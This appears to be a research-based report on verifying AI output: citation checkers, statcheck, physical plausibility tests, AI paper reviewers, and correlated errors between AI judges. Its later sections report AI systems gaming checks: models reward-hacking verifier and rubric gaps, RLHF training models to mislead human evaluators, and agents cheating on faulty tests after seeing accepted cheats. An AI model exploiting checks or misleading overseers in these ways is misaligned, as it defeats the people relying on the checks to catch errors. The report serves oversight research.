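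The list did not help participants, who were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Experts later examined the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

After their research, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less than when the answer was right. Many treated a failure to find contradicting information as support for the answer. One participant who had become more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

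Evidence-only assistance can't fully prevent this, because an overseer who doesn't see the checker's verdict still sees the output under review and may already expect it to be right. Participants here recorded their own estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, much as Tufano and colleagues advised code reviewers to finish their own review first. They still became more confident in wrong answers, perhaps because people who know no Lojban have little basis for an opinion of their own.

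## Checking citations, statistics and physical plausibility

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, a simple program confirmed that every quotation matched its source word for word. Other fixed programs can check whether a cited paper exists, whether the numbers in a statistical result are consistent with one another, and whether a predicted molecule obeys basic chemistry. Each program checks only one narrow property, so someone still has to judge the rest, which AI reviewers of scientific papers now also attempt to do.

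### How a citation verifier works

A citation verifier looks up a reference in databases of publications. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes one that works roughly as follows:

1. It parses the reference, which means separating the title, the authors and any identifier, such as a DOI, the permanent code that many publishers give a paper.
2. It looks up the identifier and compares the title registered there with the cited title.
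3. If this doesn't confirm the reference, it searches two large databases, Crossref and OpenAlex, for the cited work.
4. It reports an outcome, such as "verified", "partial match", "not found" or "not checked".
5. For doubtful references, it searches again and compares the authors' surnames.

Some other verifiers also compare the year and the journal.

Titles often don't match letter for letter, because authors drop subtitles and make typing errors. Verifiers therefore calculate how similar two titles are, for example with

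similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed / length of the longer title)

İlter requires the cited and registered titles to be at least 85% similar. Suppose a reference cites "Sleep quality and memory in older adults", and the database contains only "Sleep quality and memory in young adults". Each title has 40 characters, and turning one into the other takes 5 edits, so the similarity is 87.5% and the formula alone would accept the wrong paper. İlter added a rule that every important word in the cited title must have a close counterpart in the registered one. "Older" has none, so the match fails.

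The "not checked" outcome is for lookups that fail, for instance because a database doesn't respond. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* shows that, in a test of AI answers about orthodontics, treating failed lookups as missing sources raised the measured hallucination rate from 74.2% to 89.8%.

### When the verifier is wrong

The first version of İlter's paper, in January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey articles about language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew the figure in November. The original program had read the references from PDF files, in which the spaces between words sometimes disappear. It therefore joined DOIs to the text that followed them, looked up the malformed DOIs and recorded them as hallucinated. It also mistook pieces of tables for references, and it found no references in 16 of the 50 articles.

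İlter then took the references from the authors' source files and reviewed the doubtful ones by hand, with help from Claude. Of 9,012 checkable references, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. The first version had flagged 939 citations but none of these 13, nine of which were in articles from which that version had extracted nothing.

The fabrications were also hard to catch. Nine of them combined details of real publications. One gave the correct arXiv number of a real paper, Self-Refine, but with invented authors and extra words in the title. Looking up the number leads to a paper with a similar title, which seems to confirm the reference. Comparing authors exposed only two of the nine, partly because the altered titles often kept the search from finding the real work. No second person checked İlter's verdicts, but the examples show that a reference can pass several automatic checks and still be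 false.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five verifiers on 104 references that they had checked by hand:

| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 problematic references, so the exact figures may not hold for other papers. Still, RefChecker wrongly flagged half of the real references. If one or two references in a thousand were fabricated, as in İlter's sample, RefChecker would raise about 500 false alarms for every one or two fabricated references it caught.

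A verifier that searches more thoroughly can do much better. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu et al., 2026) ran one on 2.2 million references from papers at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. Before flagging a reference, the verifier also searches the general web and has a language model parse the text again. It flagged only 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these and confirmed 739 as invalid. Of the rest, 1,301 were real papers and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. A precision of 29% is low, but people had to check only 2,530 references instead of 2.2 million.

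The number of invalid references this verifier missed is unclear. The team checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found no errors. But at the rate İlter measured, 400 random references would contain fewer than one fabrication on average, so a sample of that size was unlikely to reveal a problem.

Language models did badly when asked directly whether references were valid. *GhostCite* tested 13 models with web search on 100 references, half of them invalid. On average, the models were right 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A result below chance suggests that the references were misleading or that something went wrong with the answers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Even with these caveats, the result is a good reason to look references up in a database first.

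### How common fabricated references are

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a way to estimate the total without deciding whether each reference is real. They tried to match 111 million references in four collections of scientific papers to known publications. Some references had always failed to match, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers treated the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase above it:

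estimated fabrication rate = share unmatched now − share unmatched before

By August 2025, the estimated share of references that were fabricated ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, a repository for biology papers, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mostly social science and law. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. They were spread thinly over many papers. Peer review removed few of them. When bioRxiv papers were later published in journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. That fits the survey in *GhostCite*, in which 76.7% of reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

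A second audit, published in *The Lancet*, covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. It found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Both audits found that fabrication is rising fast, but their estimates of how common it is differ widely. The *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabrications among about 97 million references, or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for a similar set of biomedical papers is 0.27%, or one in 370. The *Lancet* audit includes earlier years, when fabrications were rarer, but its strict definition probably explains more of the gap. It checked only references with an identifier, and counted one as fabricated only if the identifier belonged to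 something else and the title appeared in no major database. *Practical Neurology* notes that the audit estimated its precision but not its recall. The audit's count is therefore best read as a minimum.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI invented material. It had about 712 entries in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). But the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, which Charlotin mostly credits to better AI models and tools. The database contains only fabrications that a court noticed, so it is little help in estimating how many got through.

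### Does the source support the claim?

A real source can still be the wrong one. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches common mistakes in AI-written legal documents to the checks that catch them:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A citation lookup |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later decisions affect earlier ones |
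| The case doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that offers a free citation lookup. The first two checks mostly require good records. The third takes judgement, because even an accurate quotation can mislead. Judges often summarise the losing side's argument before rejecting it. If a model quotes a sentence from that summary as the court's ruling, the lookup will find the case and a word-for-word comparison will find the sentence, but only someone who reads the surrounding page will notice the mistake.

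As models improve, this kind of error may matter more than invented cases. Hicks describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or gave up points their client didn't need to concede. A verifier can still save the overseer time by opening the cited page, a simple form of evidence-only assistance.

### Recomputing a p-value

Numbers in a scientific paper can be inconsistent with each other, and a program can detect this without using any knowledge of the subject. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. For several common tests, it can be calculated from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number that usually depends on the sample size). Nuijten and Polanin (2020) describe *statcheck*, a free program that recalculates p-values this way.

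Suppose an AI-written paper reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01". Statcheck would proceed like this:

1. It recognises the pattern as a t-test with 28 degrees of freedom and a test statistic of 2.20.
2. It calculates how much of the t distribution with 28 degrees of freedom lies beyond 2.20 in either direction. The answer is about .036.
3. It compares this with the reported .01 and flags an inconsistency.
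4. It checks whether the mistake changes the conclusion. Both values are below .05, the usual limit for calling a result statistically significant, so here it doesn't. If the paper had reported .06, statcheck would also have flagged a decision error.

Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because any t between 2.195 and 2.205 gives a p-value of about .036 or .037. But statcheck can't identify which number is wrong. A p-value of .01 would be correct for a t of 2.76, so the author may have mistyped the t. Statcheck also doesn't test whether the experiment took place. If a model invents a value for t and calculates p from it correctly, the result passes.

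Statcheck can also make errors when a paper needs to correct for multiple tests. Researchers who run several tests have more chances of a fluke, and a common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With three tests, the .036 above becomes about .11. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) points out that statcheck would flag a paper that reports the corrected value next to the original t, and accept one that left out a necessary correction. Statcheck's developers had already acknowledged the problem of corrected values in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, the paper to which the 2016 paper responds. They expected it to have little effect on their results, because only 0.3% of the papers they scanned mention "Bonferroni". But the typical paper contained 11 test results,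 which suggests that many papers lacked a correction, an omission statcheck can't detect.

Statcheck's biggest weakness is recall. In *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results*, it extracted 648 (57.9%) of 1,120 hand-coded results. It reads only results in American Psychological Association format, and *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) lists many variations that it skips, such as a semicolon instead of a comma before the p. Statcheck leaves the skipped results out of its report, so an overseer may wrongly assume that it checked them. Böschen, who developed a rival extraction program, concludes that people shouldn't use statcheck to look for irregularities at all.

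Statcheck seems useful because the errors it can find are common. It flagged at least one inconsistency in 8,273 of 16,695 psychology articles that had results it could read. It also seems to have helped journals that adopted it. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two psychology journals that introduced statcheck into peer review with two similar journals, using more than 7,000 articles from before and after the change. Inconsistencies fell steeply at the journals that used it. The researchers could not assign journals to use statcheck at random, so other reforms at those journals may explain part of the decline. The comparison also covers only results that a program could extract.

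### Possible, but still wrong

Programs can test physical claims for consistency in a similar way. The simplest test is to attach a unit to every number and compare the units on both sides of an equation. A stone dropped from rest falls a distance of ½gt², where g is in metres per second squared and t is in seconds. The seconds cancel, leaving metres, the correct unit for a distance. If an AI model writes ½gt instead, the result is in metres per second, a unit of speed, and the program reports a mismatch. If the model writes gt², the units still agree, so the program reports no mismatch even though the answer is twice the true distance.

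Other checks use conservation laws, under which some total stays the same. Chemical reactions don't create or destroy atoms, so a program can check an equation by counting the atoms of each element on both sides. The equation CH₄ + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O fails because it starts with four hydrogen atoms and ends with two. The correct equation for burning methane, CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O, passes. The reverse of that equation also passes, although carbon dioxide and water don't turn back into methane and oxygen by themselves.

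Geometry offers a stricter test. Drug researchers use docking programs to predict a small molecule's pose, which is its position and shape when attached to a protein. The free tool PoseBusters tests whether a pose is chemically and physically plausible. *PocketVina Enables Scalable and Highly Accurate Physically Valid Docking through Multi-Pocket Conditioning* (2025) lists many of its checks. For example, bond lengths must fall within known limits, certain rings of atoms must be flat, and the molecule must keep its original atoms and bonds. PoseBusters also checks for clashes, where atoms overlap.

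*PoseBusters* (2023), which introduced the tool, reported that the AI docking methods of the time failed to produce physically valid poses. Researchers had mostly judged such methods by how close the predicted pose was to the real one, but a pose can be close on average and still contain an impossible bond.

Newer methods still fail often. *PMO-Dock* (2026) applies PoseBusters to 1,335 molecules that four computer methods had designed to score well in docking. QuickVina, a conventional program, predicted the poses, and 55.7% passed every check. When the researchers used QuickVina on 308 molecules known to attach to proteins, only 77.3% passed, so the design methods aren't responsible for every failure.

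A pose can also pass these checks and still be wrong. Shifting a correct pose by 3 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) doesn't change any bond lengths or angles, so the pose is still physically possible as long as the molecule doesn't bump into the protein. But it is wrong by the usual standard, which allows an average error of up to 2 ångströms. PoseBusters can also apply this standard, but only if someone has already measured the true pose in a laboratory. For a new protein without that measurement, the overseer learns only that the prediction could be right.

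### AI reviewers of scientific papers

These tools cannot detect many of the errors in papers. To test AI reviewers, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants mistakes in manuscripts, including a claim that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". Statcheck would miss this mistake because the claim includes no test statistic from which to recalculate the p-value. A reader who knows that significance usually requires a p-value below .05 would see the contradiction immediately.

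*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what AI reviewers contribute. The researchers chose 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences whose original peer reviews were public, most of them from *Nature Communications*. They gave three AI agents the version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen, along with any figures, supplementary files and code. The agents could run programs and search the web, except for the publisher's site. Each agent wrote up to five criticisms per paper.

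Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
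| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant. The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI reviewers, because human reviews averaged almost nine and often included small points. But the scientists picked the best human reviewer after reading the reviews, which made the comparison harder for the AI reviewers.

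About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. Each AI review contained about four criticisms, so roughly one per review was new, and 82% of these new criticisms were correct. Some came from reading the code. In a physics paper, GPT-5.2 found that the main equation didn't match the published algorithm. The scientist who rated this comment was impressed and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long.

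Adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding human ones. When Kim and colleagues paired comments by two different AI reviewers on the same paper, about 21% of the pairs made the same criticism, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 46% of the points that a human reviewer had made. These figures depend on another model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether two comments matched. It agreed with people on 93% of a test set, and the researchers adjusted for its errors.

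According to the scientists' written comments, the AI reviewers' most common mistake was not knowing what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, but the laboratory, CERN, normally keeps that information internal. AI reviewers also made excessive demands and reported things as missing that were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text that did so. An overseer can disprove that kind of complaint by searching the paper, but needs to know the field to recognise the CERN complaint as unreasonable.

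*To Err Is Human* (2025) measures how well an AI checker finds outright errors in published AI papers. In 60 randomly chosen papers, the checker reported 316 possible mistakes. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%, and considered 86 of those substantive. An author or editor would therefore receive about five warnings per paper, of which one or two would concern substantive mistakes.

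The researchers measured recall by planting 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60.0% of them. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so this figure doesn't show what share of the real errors in the 60 papers the checker missed. The checker did best on mathematical mistakes (66.7%) and worst on wrong cross-references (53.8%), such as a sentence that points to the wrong table. With so few examples, the difference could be chance. A fixed program could do part of the cross-reference checking by reporting every mention of a table that doesn't exist, but when the table exists and is the wrong one, someone has to read the sentence to catch the mistake.

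## Checks under training pressure and errors shared between models

The AI checker of scientific papers found 60% of the mistakes researchers planted, but nobody had trained a model to write papers it accepts. A check becomes less reliable once developers use it as a reward, because training makes passing outputs more common, whether they are correct or contain errors the check misses.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 500 right. A check rejects 450 of the 500 wrong answers, so its recall is 90%. Developers then reward the model for passing the check until it no longer gives the kinds of answer that the check rejects. If the remaining kinds keep their relative proportions, 909 of the next 1,000 answers are right and 91 are wrong. The model has improved a lot, but the unchanged check accepts all 91 wrong answers, so its recall has fallen from 90% to zero.

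The result can be worse on questions the model almost never gets right, because there only wrong answers that pass the check can earn a reward.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the term "silent false positive" for a wrong answer that a check accepts. A model can learn to produce such answers from repeated rewards alone, without seeing the check's code.

The training record doesn't reveal the problem either, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with verifiable rewards. If a check gave identical verdicts in two cases, training would run the same way and leave the same record, even if every accepted answer were right in one case and a third of them were wrong in the other. To tell the two cases apart, developers need information about correctness from outside the check.

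### Gaps in rules and biases in judges

A fixed rule has the same gaps every time it is applied. Developers can look for these gaps with test cases and close them, but until they do, every answer that falls into one earns the reward.

Scattered errors in a check tend to do less harm than a consistent gap. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, includes an experiment in which reversing the verdicts for up to 40% of the training questions mostly slowed or mildly weakened learning, although one model collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, a fixed rule had a gap that the model could find, and after 500 training steps the reward overstated the model's true performance by 3.5 out of 10.

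*SpecBench* (2026) measures the effect of such gaps in coding agents. It compares their scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests, which cover uses that the specification already implies. The two scores differed less for stronger models, but even the strongest did worse on the hidden tests.

An AI judge has a further weakness, because the wording of an answer can sway it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

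score = true quality + effect of the judge's biases + random noise

The biases can include a preference for long or flattering answers. Training can raise the score through either of the first two terms, so a model may learn to get higher scores from the judge without giving better answers.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained a small model to check mathematical answers, and it did well in ordinary tests. When they used its scores as the reward in training, the scores drifted away from those of a stronger model, and training eventually collapsed. Training with a rule-based checker stayed stable. This favours fixed rules for mathematics, where a program can often compare a final answer with a known one.

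Written advice has no such answer to compare with, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines a model trained this way on medical consultations. Its score for covering the right content rose by 5 points, while its score for appropriateness, which training did not reward, fell by 28, to less than half its original level. Two other AI judges, working without a rubric, preferred the original model's answers, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But for dialogue and writing tasks, both preferred the trained model, so training against a rubric doesn't always make answers worse.

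*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, with one that agreed 92% of the time. Training against the stronger judge produced fewer false gains, but that judge still newly counted some criteria as met that the panel considered unmet.

### When a person gives the approval

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about a long text, with arguments for their answers, and to write programs. Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run.

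| Task | Reward in training | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model of human judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Model of general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more accurate after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they weren't making less effort.

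The reward for programs was a fixed check. In a pilot study, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest of its tests. A fixed check that covers too little can therefore also produce work that misleads people. When they instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less. The models were weak by today's standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

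A critic trained on people's approval has the same incentive to be convincing, although planting bugs, as CriticGPT's developers did, reduces it.

Current models can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the part on political opinions, AI models shifted people's views 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

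The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

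These people were discussing politics with an AI instructed to persuade them, not checking code or facts with a critic's help. Still, the results are a reason to limit a critique to a few complaints, each with evidence. Ten plausible complaints together might convince an overseer who would have rejected each one after checking it. The AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that doesn't help an overseer who has to decide the same day.

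### When agents see what a check accepts

Agents can also start exploiting a check without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating to pass it, and honest agents could report the fault or submit code that failed the test.

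| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Had seen only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Had seen a teammate's cheat accepted | 94% |
| In a network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In such a network, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |

An accurate critic did not stop cheating from spreading between agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the team's shared record also cheated, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled "rejected". A system that rejects a cheat should therefore probably also hide it from other agents. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

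Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a faulty test, so the rates don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work.

### The chance that two checkers miss the same error

An overseer who doesn't fully trust one checker can add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same errors. Suppose one misses a share p₁ of all errors and the other a share p₂. Then

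chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors.

If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, the first part of the formula is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the square root is 0.21. If their misses are independent, 9% of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%, which is more than twice as high.

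| Correlation | Errors that both miss, out of 100 | Errors that only the second checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.39 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

When two checkers have equal miss rates, the correlation between their misses equals the share of the second checker's benefit that is lost, so a correlation of 0.5 halves that benefit. Some correlation is normal even between people, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

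### How similar models' errors are

The 0.39 in the table is a real measurement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

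effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. People often disagree on these questions too, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was equivalent to about the same number of independent judges on other tasks, including one in which it chose the better of two answers with 93% accuracy.

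*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) looked only at missed errors, which matter most here. Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in true statements to make them false, then asked three small models to judge them without any sources. The correlation between the models' misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. With changed numbers, all three models accepted the same false statement about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and with changed names, 18 times as often. Calling in a person when the judges disagree, a common safeguard, can't catch these cases.

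Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. If this trend continues, a second model will catch fewer of the first one's errors as both improve, although each will also make fewer errors.

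These similarities also affect AI judges' scores. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% of its answers correct against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

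*Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses the possibility that a judge may rate its own family's answers highly because they really are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges ranked the same medical answer. Every model ranked its own answers higher than other judges did. Hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8% of this bias.

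### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

As in the free-delivery example, an AI-written test can contain the same misreading as the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this matters. They collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming tasks, and left out those with obvious faults. Each model then wrote tests in two ways:

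- in the same conversation as the faulty program, as many users of coding assistants would do, or
- in a new conversation that contained only the task description.

The tests from the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests based only on the description. All five models did better when they hadn't seen the code. Once a model had seen the code, adding the task description helped very little, which suggests that the model based its expected results mainly on what the code did. Asking models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't remove the problem.

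Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they ran explained the difference. In one case, a model wrote nearly twice as many tests after seeing the code but found fewer faults.

To detect a fault, a test must use an input that makes the faulty program behave wrongly, and it must expect the right result. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examined these two steps separately on 6,066 harder faults. AI-written test suites completed the first step for about a third of the faults but detected only 1–2%. The tests often triggered the wrong behavior and then accepted the wrong result. Having a model rewrite the expected results from the program's description, without the code, raised detection by only about 6.6 percentage points on average.

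An overseer with limited time should therefore read the expected results in AI-written tests before worrying about how much of the code they run.

### Choosing checks that fail differently

One remedy for training pressure is to keep some checks out of training. In a simple version described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge that provides the reward and a stronger model from a different family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If the reward judge's scores rise while the stronger model's fall, the model in training is probably learning to score well with the reward judge rather than to give better answers. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, because it would shift all of that judge's scores equally.

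The reserve judge should be as different as possible from the training judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge detected the decline in the quality of medical answers but underestimated it.

A check kept out of training also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers try twenty versions of a model and release the one that does best on a hidden test, they are selecting for that test even though no model trained on it, so they need to replace such tests from time to time. Agents that improve other agents raise the same issue. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a system that kept the grade used to select agents separate from the feedback the agents saw while working. Cheating fell over successive versions on 38 cases outside the selection tests, but the study could not identify which changes were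 responsible.

The easiest way to improve tests is to write them from the requirement before the model sees the code. Konstantinou and colleagues used the same model to write the code and the tests, so their gain came from hiding the code, not from changing the author. Having a different author write the tests might add to the gain, but they did not test this. Neither step helps if the requirement is ambiguous and everyone misreads it in the same way. The better tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. SWE-ABS produced much stricter tests, but it started from a correct solution.

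Adding a different kind of checker can catch more errors than adding a better one of the same kind. If one checker misses 30% of errors, adding a second that also misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 19.5% undetected. Adding one that misses 50% but is independent of the first leaves 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. Every added checker also brings false alarms. Two independent checkers that each wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs will together flag 19%.

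Giving similar models a new source of information can also reduce shared errors. When Zhou and Lin showed their three judges a trusted source for each statement, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any of the altered statements in the main comparison. For claims about science, a crude search program, rather than the researchers, found the sources. The panel then accepted about 2% of the false claims, down from 21%, but also only about a third of the true ones, down from 60%. Sources did harm in a test where the false statements contradicted themselves. The panel accepted about 14% of those statements when it had a source for every statement, compared with 1% without sources.

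An instrument and an AI critic work very differently, so their errors should overlap less than those of two language models, but these studies did not measure the overlap. An organisation can estimate it by running both checks on 100 known errors. If each misses 30 and both miss the same 12, the correlation between their misses is (0.12 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.14. The estimate is rough with so few errors, and it holds only until somebody trains the author model against either check, because training changes which errors remain.
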